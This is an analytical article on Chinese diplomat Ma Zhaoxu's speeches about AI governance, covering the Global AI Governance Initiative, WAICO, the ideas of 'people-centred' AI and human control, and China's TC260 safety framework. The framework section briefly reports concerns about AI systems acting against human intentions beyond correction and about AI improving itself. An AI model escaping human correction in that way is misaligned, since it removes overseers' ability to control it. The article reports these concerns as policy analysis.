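# Ma Zhaoxu on AI safety, risk and "people-centred" AI

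## Ma Zhaoxu's speeches and the initiative behind them

Ma Zhaoxu (马朝旭, born 1963) is a Chinese diplomat who has been Executive Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs since January 2023. In 2024 and 2025 he gave speeches on the governance of artificial intelligence, some to workshops for officials from developing countries, one to an intergovernmental meeting in Shanghai and two at the United Nations in New York. Together they set out his government's position that AI should serve people, stay under human control and be open to all countries on equal terms. All of them refer to the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), which China issued in October 2023.

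Ma speaks about AI as a diplomat rather than a technologist. He studied international relations at Peking University, joined the foreign ministry in 1987 and was for a time its chief spokesman. After serving as ambassador to Australia, he represented China at the UN in Geneva (2016 to 2018) and New York (2018 to 2019). He returned to Beijing as a vice minister in July 2019, with international organisations and arms control among his duties. As executive vice minister, he runs the ministry's daily work and holds the rank of full minister.

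In the full English texts of his speeches, the ministry calls Ma "Deputy Foreign Minister" or "Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs", while in its summaries of the same events it calls him "Vice Foreign Minister". All three refer to the same job, *fu buzhang* (副部长) in Chinese, because translators render *fu* as either "vice" or "deputy".

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). He was giving the keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is dated 20 October. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN at the time, then sent the same text to the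 Secretary-General. His *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) asked for the text to be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable development to the convention banning biological weapons. The UN's copy lists English as the original language, so the English wording appears to be China's own and not a UN translator's.

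The Initiative is a statement of principles. It has no signatories, deadlines or enforcement body, and China introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest the following". Three opening paragraphs describe AI as a source of both opportunity and unpredictable risk, and ask countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. Eleven unnumbered paragraphs follow. In order, and with numbers added here for reference, they cover:

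1. People-centred development. AI should increase human well-being, on condition that society stays secure and people's rights and interests are respected. It should also help with problems such as climate change.
2. National sovereignty. Suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs.
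3. AI for good. Countries should prevent misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and be prudent with military AI.
4. Equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. This paragraph also supports open-source AI and opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".
5. Testing and assessment by level of risk, with stricter or lighter management to match. The same paragraph contains the demand that AI always remain under human control.
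6. Laws and rules, with protection for privacy and data.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination in data, algorithms and products.
8. Ethics, including ethical review and clear lines of responsibility.
9. Wide participation and decisions by consensus, with respect for differences in national policy.
10. Technology for governing AI, including the use of AI to prevent AI risks.
11. A greater voice for developing countries, help for them in closing the gap in AI, and discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

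Human control is one clause in the list's fifth paragraph, among duties that China assigns to research and development organisations, although it sounds like a leading principle when Ma names it in a speech. A good part of the document concerns relations between states. The second, fourth and eleventh paragraphs are about who may build AI, who may sell it to whom and who writes the rules. "Unilateral coercive measures" is a standard Chinese diplomatic term for sanctions and similar restrictions, and American controls on exports of advanced chips to China are the obvious target.

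China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already offered a shorter version of the Initiative on the day it was announced. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) reduced it to five "core components": people-centred development combined with AI for good, equal treatment, risk-level testing, broadly agreed rules with a role for the UN, and help for developing countries. The remarks left out privacy, discrimination, ethics and the phrase "human control", although the spokesperson did say that AI should be "controllable". This selection was quite close to the one Ma would make in his speeches.

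### The known speeches

Ma spoke about AI on at least five occasions. Two were sessions of a training course in "capacity building", the UN's term for the training, technology, money and advice that help poorer countries develop and govern AI.

- 3 September 2024, Shanghai, by video. Ma addressed the opening of the first Workshop on AI Capacity Building, which China and the UN ran together over four days. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke at the opening, according to SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024), an account from the city's economy and informatization commission. The ministry's text, Ma (2024), *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, has the next day's date.
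- 12 May 2025, Tsinghua University, Beijing. This was the opening of the second workshop. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*, put the participants at "nearly 40 countries and regional organizations". Zhao (2025), in *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building*, a China Daily report, gave a more exact count of 37 representatives from 35 developing countries.
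- 26 July 2025, Shanghai. Ma spoke at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which accompanies the annual World AI Conference. Premier Li Qiang had opened the event that morning and proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The ministry published the afternoon speech four days later as Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.
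- 24 September 2025, New York. Ma addressed the UN Security Council's high-level meeting on AI and international peace and security. The available record is a summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).
- 25 September 2025, New York. The next day he spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that UN member states had recently created alongside a scientific panel on AI. This text has the same opening title as the Shanghai one: Ma (2025), *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.

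All five audiences were diplomats and officials rather than AI researchers or developers, and many came from developing countries. A speaker who wants the support of such countries' governments has good reason to dwell on access to the technology and less reason to discuss how an advanced model might fail. The share of a speech that Ma gives to each subject is therefore only a rough guide to Chinese priorities.

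No AI speech by Ma from before September 2024 has turned up, and none from 2026.

### Who spoke for the ministry in 2026

Ma was still in office and handling great-power diplomacy in July 2026, when he spent two days in the United States at American invitation (China Daily, *Vice-foreign minister visits US, meets senior officials*, 2026). Sina's *马朝旭访美 是否将推动中美人工智能领域合作* (2026) reports that Bloomberg asked at the foreign ministry's press conference on 24 July whether the visit would advance cooperation on AI. Spokesman Lin Jian replied that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI. He did not say whether Ma had discussed the subject in his meetings.

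In 2026, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister and so junior to Ma, spoke at both kinds of event that Ma had addressed in China. On 18 July he spoke at the Shanghai high-level meeting to representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). On 7 September he opened the fourth capacity-building workshop, at Peking University, according to Yicai's *外交部部长助理刘彬出席第四期人工智能能力建设研讨班开班式* (2026). Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reports that participants came from 37 countries. Liu also met representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam on 31 July, when they were signing the agreement to establish WAICO, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting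 with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Other Chinese officials also spoke on AI. Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, opened the third workshop in October 2025. He answered journalists' questions before the World AI Conference on 7 July 2026, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), and spoke at a UN-attended meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an in August. The Global Dialogue that Ma had helped to launch held its first session in Geneva, where China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on AI divides on 6 July, according to another ministry notice, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

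Xi gave the keynote in Shanghai in 2026. The premier had given it a year earlier, so the event had gone up in rank. The workshops had also never had one regular speaker, and the change from Ma to Liu was not a sign of lost interest.

### How to read these texts

Ma speaks for his government, so a text he delivers is good evidence of its public position but weak evidence of what he privately thinks. Readers also need to know whether a text published by the ministry is a full speech or a readout, which is the ministry's own summary, usually a few paragraphs in reported speech. Full texts exist for all five of Ma's speeches except the one to the Security Council.

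Ma's Shanghai speech of July 2025 is available both in full and as a ministry readout, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), which came out the night of the speech. The readout has two paragraphs of substance. It omits the three goals that Ma set for WAICO, the idea of a Shanghai headquarters, his praise for the Global AI Governance Action Plan released that day, and his complaint about "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism". Some of the wording also differs: Ma supports the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance in the full text, and in a "core role" in the readout.

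That last difference probably doesn't reflect a change in how much authority China wants the UN to have. Ma also met Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, on the same day, and the ministry's readout of that meeting, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025), uses "main channel" again. A summariser or translator more likely introduced the difference. There is no full text of the Security Council speech to check against its readout, so a topic's absence from the readout is very weak evidence that Ma didn't raise it.

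Outsiders have had the same trouble with speeches by Xi Jinping, the most senior speaker. Rebecca Arcesati, a researcher at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's 2026 keynote, that Xi's richest earlier speeches on AI were given in closed Politburo study sessions. Outsiders saw only summaries of those speeches.

The wording also varies between English translations. The full text of the Tsinghua speech has "cooperative governance", while its readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025), has "collaborative governance". The Shanghai readout has "joint governance". All three terms seem to express the same idea. Sun's Xi'an speech circulates in two English versions that give the event different names. It is a "Convening" in the ministry's version,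 Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, and a "United Nations Dialogue" in the version on a Fudan University site, Sun (2026), *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". People who work on AI in English tend to use "safety" for systems that fail or misbehave and "security" for attackers and threats to the state. The ministry's English has Ma speaking of "safety and controllability" in the full text from Shanghai and of "security and controllability" in the Security Council readout. Readers cannot tell from the English noun which kind of danger he had in mind.

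The English text of the Initiative introduces AI for good with "must" and the other ten points with "should". This is weak evidence that China regards AI for good as more binding than the rest, because the spokesperson's summary two days earlier used "should" for both AI for good and people-centred development.

Chinese officials reuse approved phrases, often word for word, so a striking remark may not be the speaker's own. At Tsinghua, Ma called AI the crystallisation of humanity's collective wisdom and said that it was "not a game reserved for the wealthy nations or the rich people". Five months later Sun used both ideas at the third workshop, in nearly the same words, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). Such repetition shows that the ministry has settled on a line, and it makes changes in wording easier to spot. By July 2026 the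 familiar "AI for good" had become AI "for the positive and for good" in the readout of Liu's remarks, which attributed the longer phrase to Xi's keynote.

Officials commonly put first what they most want an audience to remember, so the order of principles can carry meaning. People-centred development comes first in the Initiative, in the list of principles that Ma gave in Shanghai, and among the demands in the Security Council readout. At the launch of the Global Dialogue one day later, it came fourth of five, after sovereign equality, the international rule of law and multilateralism. The order changed because Ma built this speech on the Global Governance Initiative, a broader set of proposals about the international system that Xi had recently put forward, and kept its five headings in sequence, rather than because China had changed its position. Delegates still heard three principles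 about the rights and conduct of states before the one about people.

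## What "people-centred" and "AI for good" mean in his speeches

Ma's speeches come closest to defining "people-centred" in the fourth principle he listed in New York. He told the delegates that AI should advance human civilisation, and that every country should benefit from it and be able to use it to develop its own economy and society. The beneficiaries he names are countries. He doesn't mention individuals judged by algorithms, such as job applicants or patients, whom readers who know the phrase from English-language writing on AI ethics might expect him to discuss.

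In Ma's speeches, "people-centred" AI roughly means AI that makes people everywhere better off, by giving every country a fair share of the technology and a say in its rules. The Chinese phrase, *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), means "taking people as the root". It would translate the European Union's "human-centric" equally well, so the wording alone does not distinguish the two ideas.

### The AI divide and capacity building

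The English text of the 2024 video address, the earliest of the five speeches, contains neither "people-centred" nor "AI for good". Ma spoke mainly about the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. He said that developing countries had yet to benefit fully from AI and that the divide was making development more uneven. His remedy was capacity building, which he called a priority in global AI governance. He mentioned risk in one sentence and named no particular danger.

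He tied this to A/RES/78/311, a resolution that China had sponsored and the UN General Assembly had adopted by consensus that July. It calls for policy exchanges, technical support, financial assistance, training and joint research. The resolution does not bind states. The workshops are the easiest part of the programme to observe. Participants in the first heard experts on technology and governance, visited sites and met business leaders. China Daily reported that when the third opened in October 2025, a foreign ministry spokesperson still presented the series as a way of carrying out the resolution.

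At Tsinghua in May 2025, Ma described the Initiative as taking a people-centred approach to developing AI for good, with people's well-being and economic and social progress as the goal. He then applied both ideas mainly to the unequal distribution of AI. He said AI is not a game for wealthy nations or rich people, and the mention of rich people extends the complaint to inequality inside countries. He also asked for easily accessible AI services for small businesses and the general public. These remarks are the best evidence in the speeches that "people" is not merely a polite word for states. Even so, the people he had in mind are those who lack access to AI. He did not discuss people whom an AI system has treated unfairly, or whose government uses one against them.

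Ma uses "non-discriminatory" in a similar way. The Initiative applies the idea to data, algorithms and products, to protect people from biased systems. At Tsinghua, Ma called for a non-discriminatory environment in which developing countries could build capacity. In the Security Council summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the word describes the environment for scientific and technological development, and opposition to "unilateralism and protectionism" follows immediately. Here the discrimination seems to be against countries that cannot buy chips or software.

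Ma's example of fair access was DeepSeek, a Chinese company's large language model. He praised it as open-source, cheap and capable, and said it had set a new paradigm for AI development. The implied argument is that a country that can download a good model and run it at low cost needs neither its own leading laboratory nor a contract with an American one. It still needs computers, electricity and skilled staff, which capacity building is supposed to help provide.

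The argument also depends on Chinese models staying open, which Beijing may not allow. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites press reports that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work. Restrictions would take away much of what Ma offered at Tsinghua. As of August 2026 they were only a possibility, and Chinese open models were still spreading fast. Alibaba's Qwen family had reached or nearly reached a billion downloads.

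### AI for good

"AI for good" is the looser phrase. In the Initiative it covers both beneficial uses of AI and the prevention of misuse, and Ma repeated both parts at Tsinghua. He never set out a test for telling a good use from a bad one. The closest he came was in New York, where he listed fields in which he said China's capacity-building plan was already helping people, including healthcare, drug research, crop yields, education and early warning of disasters. No government would object to any of these, and uses that divide opinion, such as facial recognition by the police or automated censorship, do not come up.

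"AI for good" often appears with "for all". China's plan is called the AI Capacity Building Action Plan "for Good and for All", and Chinese officials were still using the pair, *xiangshan puhui* (向善普惠), in November 2026. Because "for all" is about who benefits, "good" AI in the paired phrase largely means AI that reaches everybody, and the principle then differs little from the people-centred one.

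In Shanghai, Ma used "AI for good" in a third way, as the purpose of coordinating national rules, which was one of his goals for WAICO. WAICO is the best case for seeing what the slogans mean in practice.

### WAICO as a test

Ma gave the proposed organisation three goals in July 2025, in this order:

1. Innovation. WAICO should be a platform "connecting supply with demand" and should lower barriers to the movement of "production factors" between countries. This is an economist's term for inputs, which in AI would include chips, data, money and skilled workers.
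2. The AI divide. WAICO should help countries of the Global South, a loose name for the developing world, to build capacity, so that all developing countries benefit equally. It would do this partly by carrying out the 2024 resolution and China's own action plan.
3. Governance "to ensure AI for good". Members should coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually arrive at a framework that most countries accept, with full respect for differences in national policy.

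The first goal is trade, the second is help for poorer countries and the third is rules. Ma said openly that China hoped to use its "first mover advantage" in AI, particularly Shanghai's. The goal that includes the words "AI for good" is about agreement between governments and does not mention misuse or dangerous systems. Given the promise to respect each country's policies, it is hard to see how WAICO could call any member's use of AI bad.

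A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that "adheres to the people-centered principle" and is meant to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the principle much as Ma had. The day after the signing, he told UN Secretary-General António Guterres that WAICO would put people first and help the Global South to keep pace and avoid a new "intelligence divide", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026).

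A Chinese-language Xinhua report of 19 July listed the organisation's plans. Capacity building had moved up to first place, as the "priority". Matching supply with demand came second, together with industrial cooperation and open-source projects, and support for the UN's role came third. The new order suits a membership made up largely of developing countries. Xinhua also reported that joining would not affect a country's dealings with others or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. That is attractive to governments, but it also means that members probably take on few duties to each other or to their own citizens. Neither this report nor the ministry's summary mentions a budget or any right that an individual could use.

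Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By 9 November 2026 there were 38 founding members, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters, according to Xinhua. The published signings total 37 if the original 29 included China and 38 if they did not, so it is unclear whether another country joined in the autumn.

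WAICO had not begun normal work by then. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first country to do so. He described the organisation as still in preparation and said China would now push to get it running. Its effect on the AI divide is therefore still unknown, more than a year after Ma presented it as a practical answer to the problem.

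### The European Union's human-centric AI

The EU uses a similar adjective, "human-centred", for a different idea. António Costa, President of the European Council, described the EU's approach when the September 2025 Security Council debate at which Ma had appeared resumed. He said it was grounded in "dignity, democracy and the rule of law", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an automatic transcript. He presented the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as that approach in practice.

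That law bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, and lets people complain to a regulator if they think someone has broken it. Within the Act's scope, a person can therefore hold a company or public body to the principle. However, the Act leaves out military and national-security uses, which is a large gap.

Under Ma's principle, the claim belongs to a country. His principle and Costa's can each miss a real wrong that the other covers. A government that shared its AI generously with poorer states but used it at home to track dissidents could satisfy the people-centred principle as Ma stated it on 25 September, but it would fail Costa's. A government that protected its own citizens carefully but refused to sell advanced chips to developing countries could satisfy Costa's principle but would fail Ma's.

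Ma has also spoken of dignity and rights, so the contrast is not complete. According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told the Security Council that AI should raise human well-being "on the premise of respecting human dignity, rights and interests". This wording closely follows the Initiative's first principle, but it adds "dignity" and omits the condition that society stay secure. Little can be concluded from that omission because only a summary is available, but the mention of dignity is in an official text that other governments can quote back to China. The summary gives no account of who would protect those rights, or against whom, and Ma does not return to the point in the full texts of his other speeches. The rights he does spell out, in New York, are each country's right to develop AI and to take part in governing it.

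### The criticism and the reply

Analysts outside China mainly complain that this language serves China's interests and that it leaves out what states do to their own citizens.

The bluntest case about interests appears in *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published by *The Strategist*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. It says Xi's emphasis in 2026 on openness and international cooperation appears "somewhat self-serving" because China still depends on others. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. The article also interprets Xi's objection to "overstretching" national security as an attack on American technology restrictions, which it considers hypocritical given how Beijing treats data and rare earths.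 Ma had made the same objection in New York ten months earlier, where he also warned about AI as an instrument of hegemony. His wish for "production factors" to move freely also fits this reading.

The charge is also about markets. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the rhetoric of inclusiveness has won China diplomatic ground in developing countries. If Chinese standards spread with it, they expect Chinese firms to find exporting easier and American firms to face higher costs. They are writing to persuade Washington to compete, and their forecast concerns standards that countries are still negotiating. But the commercial motive is fairly open, since Ma's first goal for WAICO was a marketplace and his capacity-building workshop at Tsinghua included visits to leading Chinese AI companies.

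A more fundamental complaint concerns rights. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that China sees AI governance as a way of entrenching state control "rather than safeguarding individual liberties". Basu adds that this could affect other countries because a Chinese language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever somebody runs it. Wong and Fedasiuk point to an AI safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If a model is considered safe partly because it avoids such subjects, a country that adopts it may import the restriction too. This concern is somewhat weaker for open models because users can modify them, though a ministry with few engineers may never do so.

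China's defenders can reply, first, that the AI divide is real and that others describe it similarly. Guterres made closing the "AI capacity gap" one of his four priorities in the Security Council debate, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the transcript of the opening session. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the same meeting that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and that today's leading models work less well in many languages other than English. She recommended smaller models, shared public computing and training programmes, most of which Ma could have endorsed.

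China has also received genuine support from the governments of developing countries. No state called for a vote on the 2024 resolution. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends to follow up on it, and Basu puts its membership at eighty countries and UN entities. Belarus told the Security Council that it "wholeheartedly" supported WAICO. At the launch in July 2026, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership, and Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

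China's offer can have value even if it is self-interested. Basu accepts that Chinese capacity building creates important opportunities for development, and that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives. He also notes that American officials went to the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi to promote American chips and software. Since both suppliers want the business, their terms matter more than their motives to a government choosing between them.

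The extent of this support is less certain. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. The WAICO signings have since made that out of date, at least for the 38 members. But he also wrote that many of these governments see value in human rights safeguards, and that still holds. Neither Guatemala's foreign minister nor Guterres treated fair shares for countries as a substitute for protecting people. The minister asked the Security Council for AI that respects human dignity and protects the most vulnerable, according to the United Nations transcript. Guterres used his speech in the opening session to call for both global norms based on human rights and more capacity building.

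The reply is therefore much better on interests than on rights. Consensus at the UN and signatures in Shanghai are good evidence that governments want what Ma is offering. But a principle about fair shares between countries directly benefits governments, so their approval cannot settle a complaint made on behalf of the people they govern.

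## Human control and risk-based management

Ma says much less about what AI might do wrong than about who gets to use it. The harms he names, from the vaguest to the most specific, are:

- "Risks and challenges" of no stated kind. This phrase, or something close to it, is in each of his first four speeches. In Shanghai, Ma called the risks "unpredictable", a word from the Initiative.
- Energy and environmental problems. He mentioned these once, in Shanghai, as something that the Global AI Governance Action Plan deals with.
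- Inequality, by which he mostly means the AI divide.
- Hegemony. At Tsinghua, Ma warned against "digital hegemony", and on 25 September 2025 he opposed the use of AI to maintain hegemony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). He named no country.
- Misuse and malicious use. At Tsinghua he didn't say by whom. At the Security Council he named terrorist groups, extremist forces and transnational criminal networks, but not what they might do with AI.
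- Military dangers, namely an arms race and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets on their own. He raised these only at the Security Council.

Nearly all of these harms come from people or governments who use AI badly or keep it from others. Autonomous weapons do act without a person, but only because somebody built them to. A civilian AI system that worked around its operators' instructions would fit on the list only under "risks and challenges". Ma also leaves out disinformation, invasion of privacy and biased algorithms in the first four speeches, though the Initiative covers all three.

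### The safety passage at Tsinghua

Ma's fullest general statement on safety is a single sentence in the Tsinghua speech. In it, he described the Initiative without adding to it, saying that it called for trustworthy AI "that can be monitored and traced" and for constant work on laws and rules "to ensure that AI remains under human control".

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, and tracing means working out afterwards how it came to do something, such as which data it used, which version of the model was running and who gave the instruction. If a bank let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks rather than only answering questions) make payments, monitoring would let staff see a strange payment as it happened, and tracing would help them find the cause the next day. Neither would stop the payment, which would take someone with both the authority and the technical means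 to interrupt the agent. Ma doesn't say who that should be.

Under the Initiative, the organisations that develop AI should keep it under human control and make it more explainable and predictable. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the demand for better laws comes in the next paragraph, which is about privacy and data. Ma combined the two paragraphs, making human control the purpose of the laws and leaving out the developers.

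Ma's wording probably differs from the Initiative's only because he was summarising a long document in a few lines, but the difference changes who is responsible. The Initiative's wording requires companies to keep control of what they build, while Ma's requires governments to write rules that secure control. A legal duty would be the stronger of the two if the law defined it, but Ma does not say what such a law would contain.

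Ma also doesn't say who would check AI systems. The Initiative asks for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but Ma left out "reviewed". The term in the ministry's Chinese text, *ke shenhe* (可审核), can also mean "auditable", so he omitted the word closest to outside inspection. Even the Initiative doesn't specify whether the company itself, a national regulator or an international body would do the reviewing, so a government could endorse the principle and let its developers review their own systems.

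### What Ma told the Security Council

Of the five speeches, Ma's speech to the Security Council on 24 September 2025 is the most specific about danger. The foreign ministry published only a summary, but the United Nations transcript contains the whole speech in English. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, probably from an interpreter's words, so small differences in phrasing deserve little weight.

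Ma opened with the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. He called its role in AI governance and in managing "non-traditional security risks" indispensable. He then made four points.

Ma put the people-centred principle first and went further on it than the ministry's summary suggests. He wanted ethical norms and accountability mechanisms that set out the responsibilities and powers of everyone involved, and he said that AI research and use must follow international law. He came closest here to saying who should answer for an AI system, but he did not name anyone.

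His second point was about access to technology. He objected to "decoupling", cutting supply chains and "high fences around a small yard". The last phrase plays on an American description of US export controls. He also supported the Council in looking for uses of AI in peacekeeping and peacebuilding.

Ma raised human control under his third point, on peaceful use. He said it was essential that AI "remains under human control" and that countries prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". The UN's official record of the meeting, S/PV.10005, links the two more closely, with AI to stay under human control "at all times to prevent" such weapons. On that wording, human control is mainly a rule about weapons, and it would be a stretch to read the sentence as a comment on advanced civilian models.

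How much the rule forbids depends on what counts as "human intervention". It clearly allows a drone that picks a target and then waits for an officer's approval. It is less clear whether it forbids a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself after an officer launches it, because a person intervened at the start but not at the moment of attack. Ma didn't say which stage matters. He called for preventing these weapons but proposed no treaty, ban or other means of doing so.

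For other military uses, he called on all countries, "major countries in particular", to be prudent and responsible, to avoid an arms race and misuse that "may lead to disasters". He took the appeal to major countries from the Initiative, but not the warnings about an arms race and disasters. He cited China's 2021 position paper on military AI as evidence of its own conduct. Li Song, then China's arms control envoy, had presented the paper to a UN conference on conventional weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He said that China opposed the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority". However, a position paper only states intentions, and outsiders cannot use it to check what China's armed forces are building.

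In his fourth point, on institutions, Ma said he wanted the UN to play a central role and welcomed its new Global Dialogue and scientific panel. He wanted the Security Council to have a narrower role. Besides peacekeeping, it would pay attention to misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals and promote a joint international response. He didn't call for a resolution, inspections or a duty to report. China can veto the Council's decisions, so supporting a role for the Council limits China's freedom very little.

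The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reduces the third point to a "bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability". It omits Ma's remarks on autonomous weapons, human control, the arms race and terrorists. Someone who read only the ministry's version would reasonably but wrongly conclude that he had told the Council almost nothing concrete about danger.

### Risk-based management

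Human control applies to all AI, but nobody can supervise every program equally closely, so the Initiative uses risk-based management to decide which systems to supervise most closely. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with "tiered and category-based management" and "agile governance". Regulators would sort systems by type and by how much harm they could do, set tests and duties to match, and change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

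The Initiative doesn't say how many risk levels there should be or what belongs in each. A hypothetical low-risk case is an app that suggests captions for holiday photos. If it makes a mistake, the user can delete the caption. The developer might run basic tests and check how the app stores the photos, and a regulator might require nothing before launch.

The other is an AI agent that can open and close switches in a city's electricity grid. An error, or an intruder who took over the agent, could cut the power to a hospital. Before launch, testers would try to make the agent fail and to hijack it. Engineers would have to approve its larger actions and be able to disconnect it at once. The operator would keep records and repeat the tests after every update. If the caption app later gained access to its users' email and bank accounts, an agile regulator would move it to a higher risk level.

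The approach gets difficult because the same general-purpose model could run both products. If regulators grade only the use, they may not look closely at a powerful model until somebody has connected it to something dangerous, but grading the model by its capabilities puts burdens on the caption app too. The Initiative doesn't choose between grading the use and grading the model.

Ma doesn't mention risk levels in any of his five speeches, including the one to the Security Council. He could have repeated the ministry's spokesperson, who listed risk-level testing among the Initiative's five core components in 2023. He may have left it out because of his audiences, and also because the foreign ministry doesn't regulate Chinese AI companies.

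The omission is poor evidence that China had lost interest in the idea. On 15 September 2025, nine days before Ma addressed the Council, a Chinese standards committee published new principles for grading AI risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The omission does show that Ma asked nothing of other governments on this subject and offered them nothing. For example, he didn't suggest that countries adopt common risk levels or share test results.

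### The rules inside China

The committee is TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, most recently on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the first two versions as carrying out the Initiative, so the series is good evidence of what the Initiative's safety paragraph means within China.

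TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those in the technology itself, those that arise from its use, and wider secondary effects. It then sets out technical safeguards, management measures, and guidelines for developers, users, and the organisations that deploy and run AI. One of its five principles is about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The Chinese text has a three-page appendix on grading risks and a nine-page appendix on managing AI agents.

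The preface is blunter than anything in Ma's speeches. It describes AI as showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. It also warns that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, and that dangers in computer networks are spreading to the physical world. Yet the same document calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so it doesn't present these worries as a reason to stop.

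The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that companies that follow it may win their customers' trust. In a longer text of the interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen explains risk-based management much as the Initiative does, saying that safety measures should be stricter where developers find a higher risk and can be lighter where the risk is lower. The interviewer also said that the new version prohibits certain conduct when downloading and using open-source models. Ma had praised open source at Tsinghua without mentioning these limits.

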